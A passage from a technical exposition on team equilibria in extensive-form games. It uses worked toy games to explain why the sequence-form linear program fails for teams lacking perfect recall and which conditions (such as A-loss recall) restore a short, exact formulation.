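The coin-toss strategy is an even mixture of two pure plans. Independent teammates can play either plan, but they cannot reproduce the mixture. After announcement 0, it would require s₀g = ½ for bit 0 and guess 0, and s₁(1 − g) = ½ for bit 1 and guess 1. Then s₀ and 1 − g would both be positive, so teammate 2 would sometimes guess 1 when the bit is 0 and the announcement is 0, an outcome that has weight 0 in the mixture.

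The set of leaf weights available to independent teammates is therefore not convex, because it contains two points but not their midpoint. Farina, Celli and colleagues prove in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* that adding all the missing weighted averages of its points gives exactly the strategy polytope of correlated play, provided there is no absentmindedness.

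The minimax theorem requires convex strategy sets, and without convexity the order of commitment can matter. If the team in the bit-signalling game commits to its probabilities before the opponent does, it can guarantee only −½, the max-min value. If the opponent commits first, the team can reply with a pure plan, because some pure plan is always a best reply and teammates can follow it without a shared coin. The opponent's best commitment is then to guess by coin toss, which leaves the team with 0, the min-max value.

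This difference is called a duality gap. Against a single opponent, it equals what the team loses by having no shared randomness, because the min-max value equals the team's value under correlated play. When both sides are teams, Schulman and Vazirani show that the gap is the sum of the two teams' losses. For two teams of k players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, they calculate that the largest gap is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)). This is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, and it approaches 2, the whole range of payoffs, as k grows.

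The optimal probabilities can also be irrational. Farina uses a game in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. If the teammates choose heads with probabilities p and q, they can guarantee an expected payoff of the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is at most ¼. If three tails is worth 2 instead of 1, the guarantee becomes the smaller of pq and 2(1 − p)(1 − q). For a given pq, the second term is largest when p = q, so the best choice satisfies p² = 2(1 − p)². This gives p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 and a guarantee of 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.343.

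If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal value, that value is rational. So no such program, however large, can have this irrational guarantee as its optimum. This obstacle does not arise in the same game under correlated play, where the teammates guarantee the rational value 2/3 by both choosing heads with probability 2/3 and both choosing tails otherwise.

### The team's best Nash equilibrium

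Despite the duality gap, von Stengel and Koller justified calling the TME an equilibrium by proving that every team-maxmin strategy against a single opponent is part of a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria with the highest payoff for the team. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a short proof that also covers infinite strategy sets.

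Let n teammates play a team-maxmin strategy x with guarantee v. For any alternative strategies x′, define

S(x′, y) = Σ u(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y), with the sum running over the teammates i,

where in each term only teammate i has switched from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. Unlike the team's real payoff, S contains no products of different teammates' new probabilities. The minimax theorem therefore applies to it.

Suppose some x′ guaranteed S ≥ nv + d for some d > 0. Each teammate could then play x′ᵢ with a small probability ε and xᵢ otherwise. The chance that two or more of them switch is of order ε², so the team's real guarantee would rise by about εd. That is impossible because v is the highest guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the opponent therefore has a strategy y that holds S to at most nv whatever x′ is.

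Setting x′ = x gives u(x, y) ≤ v, and since x guarantees v, the payoff is exactly v. If one teammate alone could raise it above v, S would exceed nv, so no teammate can gain by deviating alone. Neither can the opponent, because x never yields less than v. No other Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. In any Nash equilibrium the opponent makes the most harmful reply, so the team gets only what its strategy guarantees, which is at most v.

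When teammate 1 always announces 0 and teammate 2 tosses a coin, every choice of y by the opponent gives the team −½. But if the opponent always guessed 0, teammate 2 could switch to guessing 1 and the team would win half the time, so the opponent needs to toss a coin too.

A team could settle for any Nash equilibrium, which can be easier to find than the TME. An algorithm from 2023 finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table and 1/ε. No comparable method is known for the TME. The running time still grows quickly as ε shrinks, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, give evidence that this is unavoidable even for two teammates and one opponent. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently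 Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, seek such approximations for teams with several adversaries.

The equilibrium may be bad for the team, however. In the three-penny game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both teammates to show heads while the opponent shows tails. Neither teammate can produce a match by switching alone, and the team gets 0 instead of the ¼ it could guarantee. Accepting any equilibrium also doesn't always avoid irrational numbers. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. In its only exact Nash equilibrium, a teammate chooses an action with probability (3 − √3)/6.

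### Relaying everything restores the linear program

Communicating play gives the team the most freedom and is the easiest case to compute. If a device relays everything the teammates see and do, whoever moves next knows the team's whole history, so the coordinator has perfect recall.

Celli and Gatti turn this into an algorithm that keeps the tree and its payoffs but splits the team's information sets. Two nodes stay in the same set only if they started in the same set and the team's joint sequence is the same at both. The algorithm can do this in one pass through the tree, looking up each joint sequence in a table, in time at most proportional to the square of the number of decision nodes. The new information sets have perfect recall by construction, so the sequence-form program applies.

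In the bit-signalling game, the algorithm splits B0 into B00 and B10, and B1 into B01 and B11. These are the announcer's information sets, so the resulting program is the same as the announcer's and has value 0. Teammate 1 can privately pass on the bit and publicly announce 0 every time.

| | Independent play (TME) | Correlated play (TMECor) | Communicating play (TMECom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared randomness | none | before play | before and during play |
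| Private messages during play | no | no | yes |
| Convex strategy set | not in general | yes | yes |
| Max-min equals min-max | not in general | yes | yes |
| Value of the bit-signalling game | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing it from the tree | very hard | hard in general | polynomial time |

Getting a small linear program doesn't justify assuming communication that the real teammates won't have, because the solution may require teammate 2 to act on a bit they cannot see.

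### How much a team can lose

Letting teammates share more never hurts the team, since they can ignore the extra options. Celli and Gatti measure the benefit by scaling all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, then dividing the team's value under one set of sharing rules by its value under another. On this scale, the bit-signalling game is worth ½ to the team with a shared coin and ¼ without one, a ratio of 2.

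The ratio can be far larger. In a family of games based on their examples, the opponent secretly picks one of m actions. One team member, the spy, sees this choice but makes no decisions. Each of t other teammates then picks one of the m actions without seeing anything. The team gets 1 if all t of them match the opponent and 0 otherwise.

If communication is allowed, the spy tells the teammates the opponent's choice and the team always gets 1. If the t teammates share only a random draw, they can all pick the same action, but it matches the opponent's with probability 1/m. If they randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is 1/m^t. The tree has L = m^(t+1) leaves, which gives the following ratios.

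| Comparison | Ratio of values | Most damaging case | Ratio in terms of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating to independent | m^t | m = 2 | L/2 |
| Correlated to independent | m^(t−1) | m = 2 | L/4 |
| Communicating to correlated | m | t = 1 | √L |

For example, with two actions and ten guessing teammates, the tree has 2,048 leaves. The team's value is 1 with communication, 1/2 with correlation and 1/1,024 with neither.

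Schulman and Vazirani give an upper bound on the loss, measured as a difference. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the correlated value is V, and each of k teammates has m plans, then the team loses at most (1 + V)(1 − m^(1−k)) by playing independently. Each teammate in the bit-signalling game has four plans, so the bound is ¾, while the actual loss is ½.

Celli and Gatti also measured losses in randomly generated games with three to five players. Every decision had two actions, the trees were up to 15 moves deep, and payoffs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They also varied how often a new decision node joined an existing information set, from never (perfect information) to whenever possible. They generated 20 games for each combination of settings and limited each algorithm to an hour per game.

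The average losses in the experiments were small. For three players and 2,048 leaves, the ratio between communicating and correlated play averaged below 2, although the worst-case ratio is above 45. Losses grew as the players had less information. These averages are weak evidence about games such as bridge, because random payoffs rarely make success depend on several teammates matching exactly. They suggest that the worst cases need a special structure.

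### Correlated play is easy in a full payoff table

A game can be given as a table, instead of a tree, that lists the expected payoff for every combination of the players' pure strategies. Zhang notes that a team that correlates its actions in such a game is effectively one player. Each joint plan is a row of a matrix, and the older linear program for matrix games finds the best probability distribution over the rows.

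In the bit-signalling game, the teammates have 4 × 4 = 16 joint plans and the opponent has four. The coin-toss strategy uses only two of the joint plans.

| Joint plan | Opponent always guesses 0 | Opponent always guesses 1 | Opponent repeats the announcement | Opponent inverts the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the truth, repeat it | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Announce the opposite, invert it | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

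Playing each row half the time gives an average of 0 in every column. The program does not need sequences or perfect recall, because a joint plan specifies what every teammate will do in every situation.

Independent play remains hard even with the full table, because the team's payoff still contains products of different teammates' probabilities. Correlated play is hard because the game tree can be far smaller than the table. Suppose chance draws one of 30 values instead of a bit, teammate 1 announces one bit, and teammate 2 and the opponent each have 30 possible guesses. The tree has 30 × 2 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 leaves. Teammate 1 has 2³⁰ plans, and teammate 2 and the opponent have 30² = 900 each, so the full table has about 870 trillion entries. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the table's size is useless here. A linear program about as large as the tree would have to work with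 the 54,000 leaf weights directly, and would need a short list of linear constraints that describes exactly which weights the team can produce.

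## What goes wrong when the linear program is written for a team

The tree, the payoffs and the opponent's inequalities stay the same when the announcer's program is rewritten for two teammates. But teammate 2 hears the announcement without knowing the drawn bit, so B00 and B10 merge into B0, and B01 and B11 merge into B1. Four lines of the system Ex = e must therefore become two, and neither can be a linear equation of the old kind.

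### An information set with two parents

Let t₀₁ be the weight of hearing 0 and guessing 1, and define t₀₀, t₁₀ and t₁₁ in the same way. The coordinator's equations begin as before.

| Information set | Sequence leading there | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | empty | x₀₀ + x₀₁ = x∅ |
| A1 | empty | x₁₀ + x₁₁ = x∅ |
| B0 | (A0, announce 0) or (A1, announce 0) | t₀₀ + t₀₁ = ? |
| B1 | (A0, announce 1) or (A1, announce 1) | t₁₀ + t₁₁ = ? |

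In the sequence form, the right-hand side is the weight of the one sequence that leads to the information set, but two sequences lead to B0, with weights x₀₀ and x₁₀.

Choosing x₀₀ fails if teammate 1 always announces the opposite of the bit. Then x₀₀ = 0, so both guesses at B0 get weight 0, although teammate 2 hears 0 whenever the bit is 1. Choosing the sum x₀₀ + x₁₀ fails if teammate 1 always announces 0. The sum is then 2, which allows t₀₀ = t₀₁ = 1, even though no plan can contain both guesses.

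The remaining candidate is 1. The equation t₀₀ + t₀₁ = 1 is true, and it is the line that teammate 2's own sequence form contains, since teammate 2 has made no earlier move. But it doesn't connect the guess to the announcement, and the payoff depends on that connection. Suppose all the x and t weights for single announcements and guesses are ½. The weight of the leaf with bit 0, announcement 0 and guess 0 could still take several values:

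- If the teammates use the joint coin from earlier sections, truth goes with repeating and falsehood with inverting. The leaf has weight ½ and the team's expected payoff is 0.
- If they toss separate coins, the leaf has weight ¼ and the payoff is −½.
- If they pair truth with inverting and falsehood with repeating, the leaf has weight 0. Teammate 2 is always wrong and the payoff is −1.

All three strategies have the same separate weights, so no formula in those weights, even a nonlinear one, can give the right payoff for each strategy. Carminati and colleagues state more generally that under imperfect recall, the flow equations no longer validly represent a player's strategies.

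### Guessing the same way at both nodes

Another approach gives every node h its own weight x(h), the probability that the team's plan contains every team action on the path to h. Only one path leads to each node, so the flow equations hold node by node. For example, x₀₀ = x₀₀₀ + x₀₀₁ at the node with bit 0 and announcement 0, and x₁₀ = x₁₀₀ + x₁₀₁ at the node with bit 1 and announcement 0.

These are the announcer's equations again. They allow teammate 2 to guess differently at the two nodes, which the rules forbid. If teammate 2 guesses 0 with the same probability at both, then

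x₀₀₀ / x₀₀ = x₁₀₀ / x₁₀, or, without the fractions, x₀₀₀ x₁₀ = x₁₀₀ x₀₀.

Zhang and Sandholm write this condition for any two nodes h and h′ in the same information set and any action a available there:

**x(ha) x(h′) = x(h′a) x(h)**

Here ha is the node reached when the team plays a at h. Both sides are products of unknowns, so the equation is not linear. Under perfect recall, both nodes have the same sequence, so x(h) = x(h′) and the equation reduces to the linear equation x(ha) = x(h′a). The sequence form satisfies this automatically because it uses one unknown for both sides.

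The product equation also does not hold for every correlated strategy. The following table tests it on the two plans behind the joint coin.

| Strategy | x₀₀ | x₁₀ | x₀₀₀ | x₁₀₀ | x₀₀₀ x₁₀ | x₁₀₀ x₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the truth, repeat it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the opposite, invert it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of the two | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

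Each pure plan satisfies the equation, because teammate 2 acts the same way at both nodes. Their average over the coin violates it, because an announcement of 0 is then followed by a guess of 0 when the bit is 0 and a guess of 1 when the bit is 1.

The effect of the product equation therefore depends on where it is imposed. Dropping it gives the announcer's polytope, which corresponds to communicating play. Imposing it on all weights between 0 and 1 gives exactly the strategies of teammates who randomise independently, with a value of −½ in this game. Correlated play requires imposing it only on weights that are 0 or 1, which gives the pure plans, and then taking all weighted averages of those plans. Zhang and Sandholm define the team's strategy polytope this way. They use the product equations only as the starting point for a different construction and never give them to a solver.

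### The four-clause game

Several wrong methods give the correct value for the bit-signalling game, so it is a weak test of a proposed fix. A second game, which has no opponent, is a stricter test.

1. Chance picks one of four clauses with equal probability: (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y).
2. Teammate 1 sees the clause and names one of its variables, x or y.
3. Teammate 2 hears only the name of the variable and sets it to true or false.
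4. The team gets 1 if this setting makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

For example, the clause (x or not y) is true if x is true or y is false. If teammate 1 names y, the team wins only if teammate 2 sets y to false.

The tree has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 leaves, and the team wins at eight. Teammate 1 has four information sets, one per clause. Teammate 2 has two, X and Y, each named after the variable that teammate 2 hears there. For the coordinator, X and Y each have four parent sequences, one for each clause that teammate 1 may have seen.

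The value is 3/4. A pure plan for teammate 2 sets x and y, and every such plan makes exactly one of the four clauses false. If both variables are true, for instance, the false clause is (not x or not y). The team loses whenever chance picks the false clause, so it wins at most three times in four. It wins that often if teammate 2 sets both variables to true and teammate 1 names x when the clause contains x without "not", and y otherwise. Without an opponent, shared randomness doesn't raise the value.

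### First repair: split the information sets

The most direct repair is to split teammate 2's information sets until the coordinator has perfect recall, as the algorithm for communicating play does. In the bit-signalling game, this gives the announcer's program, whose value of 0 is correct for the team, but the plan it produces may be useless.

One optimal solution found earlier is to announce 0 every time and then guess the true bit. Teammate 2 always hears 0, so it can't tell which bit to guess. The solution violates the product equation, since x₀₀₀ x₁₀ is 1 while x₁₀₀ x₀₀ is 0. If teammate 1 follows this plan, the best teammate 2 can do is toss a coin, and the team gets −½ instead of the linear program's value of 0.

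The program's other optimal solutions make the problem clearer. Any solution worth 0 must give weight 0 to all wrong guesses. Together with the inequalities for q₀ and q₁, this forces

x₀₀₀ = x₁₀₁ = s and x₀₁₀ = x₁₁₁ = 1 − s, for some s between 0 and 1.

The announcer announces 0 with probability s whatever the bit is, and then guesses right. These solutions form a line segment from "always announce 0" to "always announce 1", and its midpoint has the same leaf weights as the teammates' joint coin.

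The team can play only the midpoint. A pure team plan that always guesses right must use different announcements for the two bits, so it is either "announce the truth, repeat it" or "announce the opposite, invert it". Only an even mixture of these gives x₀₀ = x₁₀. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, returns a corner of the feasible region, and both optimal corners of this program are plans that the team cannot carry out.

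Splitting also gives the wrong value in the four-clause game. It divides X and Y by clause, so teammate 2 knows which clause chance picked and can always set the named variable correctly. The program's value is therefore 1 instead of the 3/4 that the real team gets.

Extra information never hurts the team, so the split program always gives an upper bound on the true value, but it doesn't show how loose that bound is.

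Some bridge programs make a more drastic version of the same change by analysing the endgame as if every player could see all the cards, a method called double-dummy analysis. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, tested this assumption on a simplified bridge endgame in which two defenders play as a team. The assumption led to wrong strategies and wrong game values even with only three cards left per player.

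Splitting an information set is sometimes harmless. *Ex ante coordination and collusion* compares two small games. In both, an opponent goes left or right, teammate 1 picks one of two actions, and teammate 2 then does the same without having seen either move. In the first game, teammate 1 hasn't seen the opponent's move either. Splitting teammate 2's information set by teammate 1's action gives the team nothing new, because teammate 2 already knows from the shared plan what teammate 1 will do. In the second game, teammate 1 sees the opponent's move and may act on it, so splitting lets teammate 2 respond to a move they never saw.

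The strategy polytope of the second game still has a short description. Suppose teammate 2's actions are E and F. Besides the usual equations, the description needs only one linear equation, under which the leaves ending in E have the same total weight after "left" as after "right". This is enough because teammate 2 moves in every play and always at the same information set.

The same trick does not work directly in the bit-signalling game. If teammate 1 tells the truth and teammate 2 guesses the announced bit, the leaves with announcement 0 and guess 0 have weight 1 after bit 0 and weight 0 after bit 1. In both cases teammate 2 plans to guess 0 on hearing 0, but after bit 1 they hear 1. A linear equation that compares the two cases needs an unknown for what teammate 2 would have guessed on hearing the other announcement.

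### Second repair: pair the teammates' sequences

The next repair introduces an unknown v[σ, τ] for each sequence σ of teammate 1 and each sequence τ of teammate 2, equal to the probability that the joint plan contains every action in both. The leaf weight x(z) is then v[σ, τ] for the pair of sequences that ends at z, so the payoff is linear in v and the program no longer multiplies separate weights.

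von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, introduced these unknowns for a different problem. They studied players with separate interests who receive recommended moves from a mediator, one at a time as they reach each information set. The unknowns must satisfy the following conditions:

1. No weight is negative, and v[∅, ∅] = 1, where ∅ is the empty sequence.
2. At each information set of teammate 1, for any fixed sequence τ of teammate 2, the weights of teammate 1's continuations paired with τ add up to the weight of the parent sequence paired with τ.
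3. The same holds with the teammates' roles exchanged.

Each teammate has perfect recall, so each of these equations has a single parent sequence on its right-hand side. Every pure joint plan satisfies the equations for the same reason that a single player's plan satisfies the sequence-form equations, and so does every average of pure joint plans. The equations therefore exclude no correlated strategy, but they may also allow weights that no team can produce.

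The program includes v[σ, τ] only if one of the sequences is empty or some path through the tree crosses both information sets where they end. The number of unknowns is therefore at most the product of the two teammates' sequence counts, and often much smaller. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) counts the required pairs in ten benchmark games. They range from about half of all pairs in a version of Kuhn poker to less than one per cent in a version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game.

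The same paper handles the opponent by duality, as in the two-player program, with one inequality for each of the opponent's sequences. The two programs differ only in the conditions on the team's weights.

#### The pair equations in the bit-signalling game

Each teammate has five sequences, and all 25 pairs are needed. Write A0:1 for announcing 1 at A0, B0:0 for guessing 0 at B0, and so on. The pair (A0:1, B0:0) describes a teammate 1 who announces 1 after seeing 0, and a teammate 2 who would have guessed 0 on hearing 0. No play contains both actions, but a plan can, and the equations need this weight. Two of them are

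v[∅, B0:0] = v[A0:0, B0:0] + v[A0:1, B0:0] and
v[∅, B0:1] = v[A1:0, B0:1] + v[A1:1, B0:1].

The left-hand sides add up to 1, because teammate 2 makes one guess on hearing 0. The first terms on the right are the leaf weights x₀₀₀ and x₁₀₁, and the second terms are not negative. It follows that

x₀₀₀ + x₁₀₁ ≤ 1.

The plan "always announce 0 and guess the true bit" has a total of 2, so the pair equations exclude it. By the same argument at B1, x₀₁₀ + x₁₁₁ ≤ 1. On the line segment of optimal solutions above, these two conditions become 2s ≤ 1 and 2(1 − s) ≤ 1, so s must be ½. The program over pairs therefore returns the right value and the leaf weights of the joint coin, so the second repair works in this example, where the first failed.

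#### The pair equations in the four-clause game

Teammate 1 has nine sequences here and teammate 2 has five, which gives 45 pairs. One choice of weights assigns ½ to every one-action sequence paired with the empty sequence, so teammate 1 names each variable half the time, whatever the clause, and teammate 2 sets each variable to true half the time. The remaining 32 weights are as follows.

| Clause and named variable | x true | x false | y true | y false |
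|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x or y), name x | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (x or y), name y | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (x or not y), name x | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (x or not y), name y | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| (not x or y), name x | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| (not x or y), name y | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (not x or not y), name x | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (not x or not y), name y | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

All the equations hold. In every row, the two entries for each variable add up to ½, the weight of naming that variable. For every clause, the two entries in each column add up to ½, the weight of that setting. The equations for the pairs with an empty sequence hold because ½ + ½ = 1.

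In each row, the entries for the variable that teammate 1 names are leaf weights. The eight winning leaves each have weight ½, and the eight losing leaves have weight 0. Chance picks each clause with probability ¼, so the program's expected payoff is 8 × ¼ × ½ = 1. This would mean that the team always wins, but no real plan wins more than three times in four.

The weights for different clauses contradict each other. In the rows for (x or y), teammate 1 names x exactly when x is true and also exactly when y is false, so x and y would always have opposite values in any lottery with these weights. In the rows for (x or not y), teammate 1 names x exactly when x is true and also exactly when y is true, so x and y would always have the same value. Teammate 2's settings come from a single lottery, which cannot meet both requirements.

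The equations allow this contradiction because none of them contains an unknown for the settings of x and y together. Teammate 2 chooses both settings, and the program only has unknowns for pairs made of one sequence from each teammate. The equations therefore relate teammate 1's choice to the setting of x and, separately, to the setting of y.

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2020) trace this kind of failure to the corners of the polytope that the pair equations define. They prove that the equations exactly describe two players' correlated strategies if and only if every corner has only 0s and 1s as coordinates. The polytope of the four-clause game must have a corner with fractional coordinates, because some corner achieves the program's optimum of 1 and no pure plan does.

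Farina and Sandholm also show how the trouble arises in constructing the weights step by step. Their method starts with v[∅, ∅] = 1 and repeatedly splits a known weight among the actions at an information set. In one of their examples, chance makes a move that only player 1 sees, and player 2 then sees player 1's action but not the chance move. The bit-signalling game has the same structure. Starting with the announcements and then splitting each by guess gives two totals for the weight of B0:0, one from the entries for A0 and one from the entries for A1, and nothing in the separate splits makes them agree. Starting with the guesses leads to the same problem with the announcements.

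The pair equations are exact for some classes of games, including two-player games without chance moves. For other games, a program over pairs gives an upper bound on the team's value. When the tree contains every announcement and guess, as in the bit-signalling game, this bound is at least as good as the one from splitting. But in the four-clause game, both bounds are 1.

Adding weights for larger groups of choices can remove the contradiction. In the four-clause game, it is enough to add one weight for each complete setting of x and y, and one for each combination of a complete setting and a choice by teammate 1. With four settings and eight choices, this adds only 36 unknowns. But with n variables instead of two, there are 2ⁿ complete settings.

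### Third repair: list every joint plan

Taken to its end, this enlargement leads back to the older program for matrix games, with an unknown probability p(π) for each pure joint plan π. The leaf weights are then

x(z) = Σ p(π), with the sum running over the plans that contain every team action on the way to z.

By definition, these leaf weights are exactly the ones the team can produce, so the program has the right value and returns a lottery that the teammates can play. If there is an opponent, the program accounts for them with the usual inequalities, one per sequence.

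In the four-clause game, teammate 1 has 2⁴ = 16 plans and teammate 2 has 2² = 4, so the list has 64 entries. When there is no opponent, solving the program means picking the entry with the highest score.

| Team's chance of winning | Number of joint plans |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 32 |
| 3/4 | 16 |

These numbers follow from counting the plans. For any setting of x and y, one clause is true whichever variable teammate 1 names, one is false whichever they name, and each of the other two is true only if they name the right variable. Teammate 1 therefore names the right variable for both of those two clauses in a quarter of the plans, for one of them in half, and for neither in the remaining quarter.

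The list of joint plans quickly becomes too long to write down. If the game has ten variables and all 180 possible clauses on two different variables, its tree has only 180 × 2 × 2 = 720 leaves. But teammate 1 has 2¹⁸⁰ plans and teammate 2 has 2¹⁰, which makes more than 10⁵⁷ joint plans.

Listing the plans of only one teammate helps somewhat. In *Ex ante coordination and collusion*, Farina and colleagues build an auxiliary game with a new root, where the team picks a complete plan for one teammate. The other teammate then plays knowing that plan, and the combined team player has perfect recall, so ordinary sequence weights are enough from there on. In the game with ten variables, the team would choose among teammate 2's 1,024 plans at the root, a manageable number. With 100 variables, teammate 2 has more than 10³⁰ plans, even though the original tree has only 79,200 leaves.

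An optimal lottery can leave out most of the joint plans on the list. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a polytope described by L coordinates is a weighted average of at most L + 1 corners. A team whose game has 720 leaves can therefore reproduce any correlated strategy with at most 721 joint plans. The difficulty is finding the right ones. Column generation takes advantage of the small number required by adding plans to the program a few at a time.

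### A polytope without a short description

Despite these failures, the team's problem can still be expressed as a linear program. The strategy polytope, like any polytope, is the set of solutions to a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. Maximising the team's guarantee subject to those constraints is an ordinary linear program with exactly the right value. The number of unknowns is manageable, since one weight per leaf is enough, but we lack a list of constraints short enough to write down.

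The four-clause game provides an example of a missing constraint. Every pure plan reaches at most three of the eight winning leaves, because it can win at most once per clause and never wins on the clause that its settings make false. All weighted averages of plans therefore satisfy

Σ x(z) ≤ 3, with the sum running over the eight winning leaves.

The fractional weights in the table above sum to 4. Adding this one inequality to the pair equations excludes those weights and lowers the program's value to 3/4.

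But writing the inequality requires knowing that its right-hand side is 3, which is just the value of the game multiplied by four. Different payoffs on the same tree may call for a different inequality, whose right-hand side is again the total of the best plan. A complete description needs enough of these inequalities to cover every possible choice of payoffs. Farina and colleagues warn that the number of inequalities may be exponential in the size of the tree, and *Faster Algorithms* adds that nobody knows the complete list for games in general.

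Extra unknowns can sometimes shorten such a list, as sequence weights do for one player and pair weights do for some teams. Zhang and Sandholm point out that no choice of unknowns and linear constraints is both exact and short for every team game unless P = NP.

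## Testing whether a team game escapes the problem

Many team games do have a short, exact linear program. The following polynomial-time checks find a large class of them.

1. At every information set of the team, write down the team's sequence at each node. If the sequences agree within every set, the coordinator has perfect recall and the ordinary sequence-form program is correct.
2. Where two sequences in a set disagree, find the first entry at which they differ. The pair passes if both entries name the same information set but different actions. If every such pair passes, the team has A-loss recall. Split each information set by sequence, then use the ordinary program.
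3. If some pair fails, check whether every pair would pass with the team's moves in a different order.
4. If the team has exactly two members, check the triangle-free condition described below. If it holds, use the program over pairs of sequences.

The opposing side also has to pass one of the checks, because its strategies need a short description too. A single opponent with perfect recall passes the first check.

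### Forgetting the team's own moves

The second check is whether the coordinator has A-loss recall, a condition from Kaneko and Kline's *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall* (1995). Under this condition, everything the coordinator forgets can be traced to one of the team's own earlier actions.

Zhang and Sandholm state the condition slightly more loosely. Two nodes in the same set must either share a sequence or descend from different actions at some earlier information set of the team, which need not be where their sequences first differ. The two versions agree if every set in the game passes. If the sequences already differed before that earlier set, it would itself contain nodes with different sequences, and the condition would apply to those nodes too. Repeating this argument leads back to the first difference.

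This kind of forgetting is harmless in correlated play because the teammates know the joint plan. Suppose the paths to nodes h and h′ use different actions at an earlier information set K. A pure plan prescribes only one action at K, so it cannot lead to both nodes. A teammate moving at h or h′ can therefore rule one out without having seen the move at K.

Splitting the set that contains h and h′ lets the team choose its actions at h and h′ separately. But any pure plan can reach at most one of the pieces, so it uses at most one of these choices. Copying that choice to the original set gives a plan that the team can follow in the original game, with the same leaf weights. The split therefore does not change the strategy polytope. Game theorists use the term "inflation" for a split that leaves the strategic content unchanged.

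*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) defines a game's "coarsest perfect recall refinement" as the game obtained by splitting every information set into the largest pieces compatible with perfect recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) proves that under A-loss recall, the pure plans of the original game and of this refinement produce the same leaf weights. Without A-loss recall, the original game's pure plans may produce only some of the refinement's leaf weights.

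Splitting information sets always changes what the team can do in a game that fails the second check. Such a game has two nodes in one information set with different sequences but no earlier information set at which their paths use different actions, so one pure plan leads to both nodes. After a split, the team could act differently at the two nodes, which it cannot do in the original game. A-loss recall is therefore exactly the condition under which splitting to perfect recall is harmless. Kaneko and Kline state this as a theorem about mixed strategies, which fully make up for the lack of perfect recall if and only if the player has A-loss recall.

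The refinement is the same game that the algorithm for communicating play produces. A team with A-loss recall therefore gains nothing from a private channel during play, as long as its members can share randomness beforehand.

### The matching-bits game

In a small game that passes the second check, teammate 1 picks a bit, then teammate 2 picks a bit without seeing it. The opponent then guesses a bit without seeing either. The team gets 1 if the teammates' bits match and the opponent's guess differs from them, and 0 otherwise. This is the three-penny game with the opponent's labels swapped.

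Let M be teammate 1's information set and N teammate 2's. N contains two nodes, with sequences (M, pick 0) and (M, pick 1). The sequences differ, so the coordinator lacks perfect recall. But they first differ in the action taken at the same information set, M, so the team has A-loss recall.

Splitting N by sequence gives two sets, N0 and N1. Let m₀₁ be the weight of teammate 1 picking 0 and teammate 2 picking 1, and define the other weights in the same way. The team's equations are

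m∅ = 1, m₀ + m₁ = m∅, m₀₀ + m₀₁ = m₀, m₁₀ + m₁₁ = m₁.

The opponent has one information set. If they guess 0, the team wins only when both teammates picked 1, and if they guess 1, only when both picked 0. The program therefore maximises q subject to

q ≤ m₁₁ and q ≤ m₀₀.

Since m₀₀ + m₁₁ is at most 1, q is at most ½. The only optimal solution has m₀₀ = m₁₁ = ½, so the value with correlated play is ½.

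This solution requires teammate 2 to pick 0 at N0 and 1 at N1, but teammate 2 cannot tell these sets apart. The teammates can still carry it out by making all their random choices before play. If they draw 0 for teammate 1, play cannot reach N1, so teammate 2 is told to pick 0. If they draw 1, teammate 2 is told to pick 1. The same conversion works in any game with A-loss recall. It did not work for the plan "always announce 0 and guess the true bit" in the bit-signalling game, because both values of the drawn bit remained possible under that plan.

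Passing the check does not help teammates who randomise independently. In the three-penny game, for example, the most they can guarantee is 1/4, half the correlated value, by each tossing a fair coin. Computing the best independent play is still hard in general, even with A-loss recall.

An equilibrium in independent play may not exist once the team is treated as one player. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* shows that a game with A-loss recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if and only if its refinement has one that prescribes the same behaviour in all pieces of each original information set. In the matching-bits game, the team's only optimal strategy prescribes different picks at N0 and N1, so the coordinator and the opponent have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

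Goofspiel is a larger game that passes the test. Each player has an identical hand of numbered cards. In each round, the players see a prize card and secretly bid one of their own cards for it, and the highest bid wins. Zhang and Sandholm note that teams in their versions of Goofspiel always have A-loss recall. When each hand has three cards and only the winner of each round is revealed, they count 2,713 sequences for a team of two, which is a small number for a linear program.

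### When one teammate learns something from outside

The bit-signalling and four-clause games fail the second check. The table compares one pair of sequences from each game with the pair in the matching-bits game.

| Game | Set | Two sequences in the set | First difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
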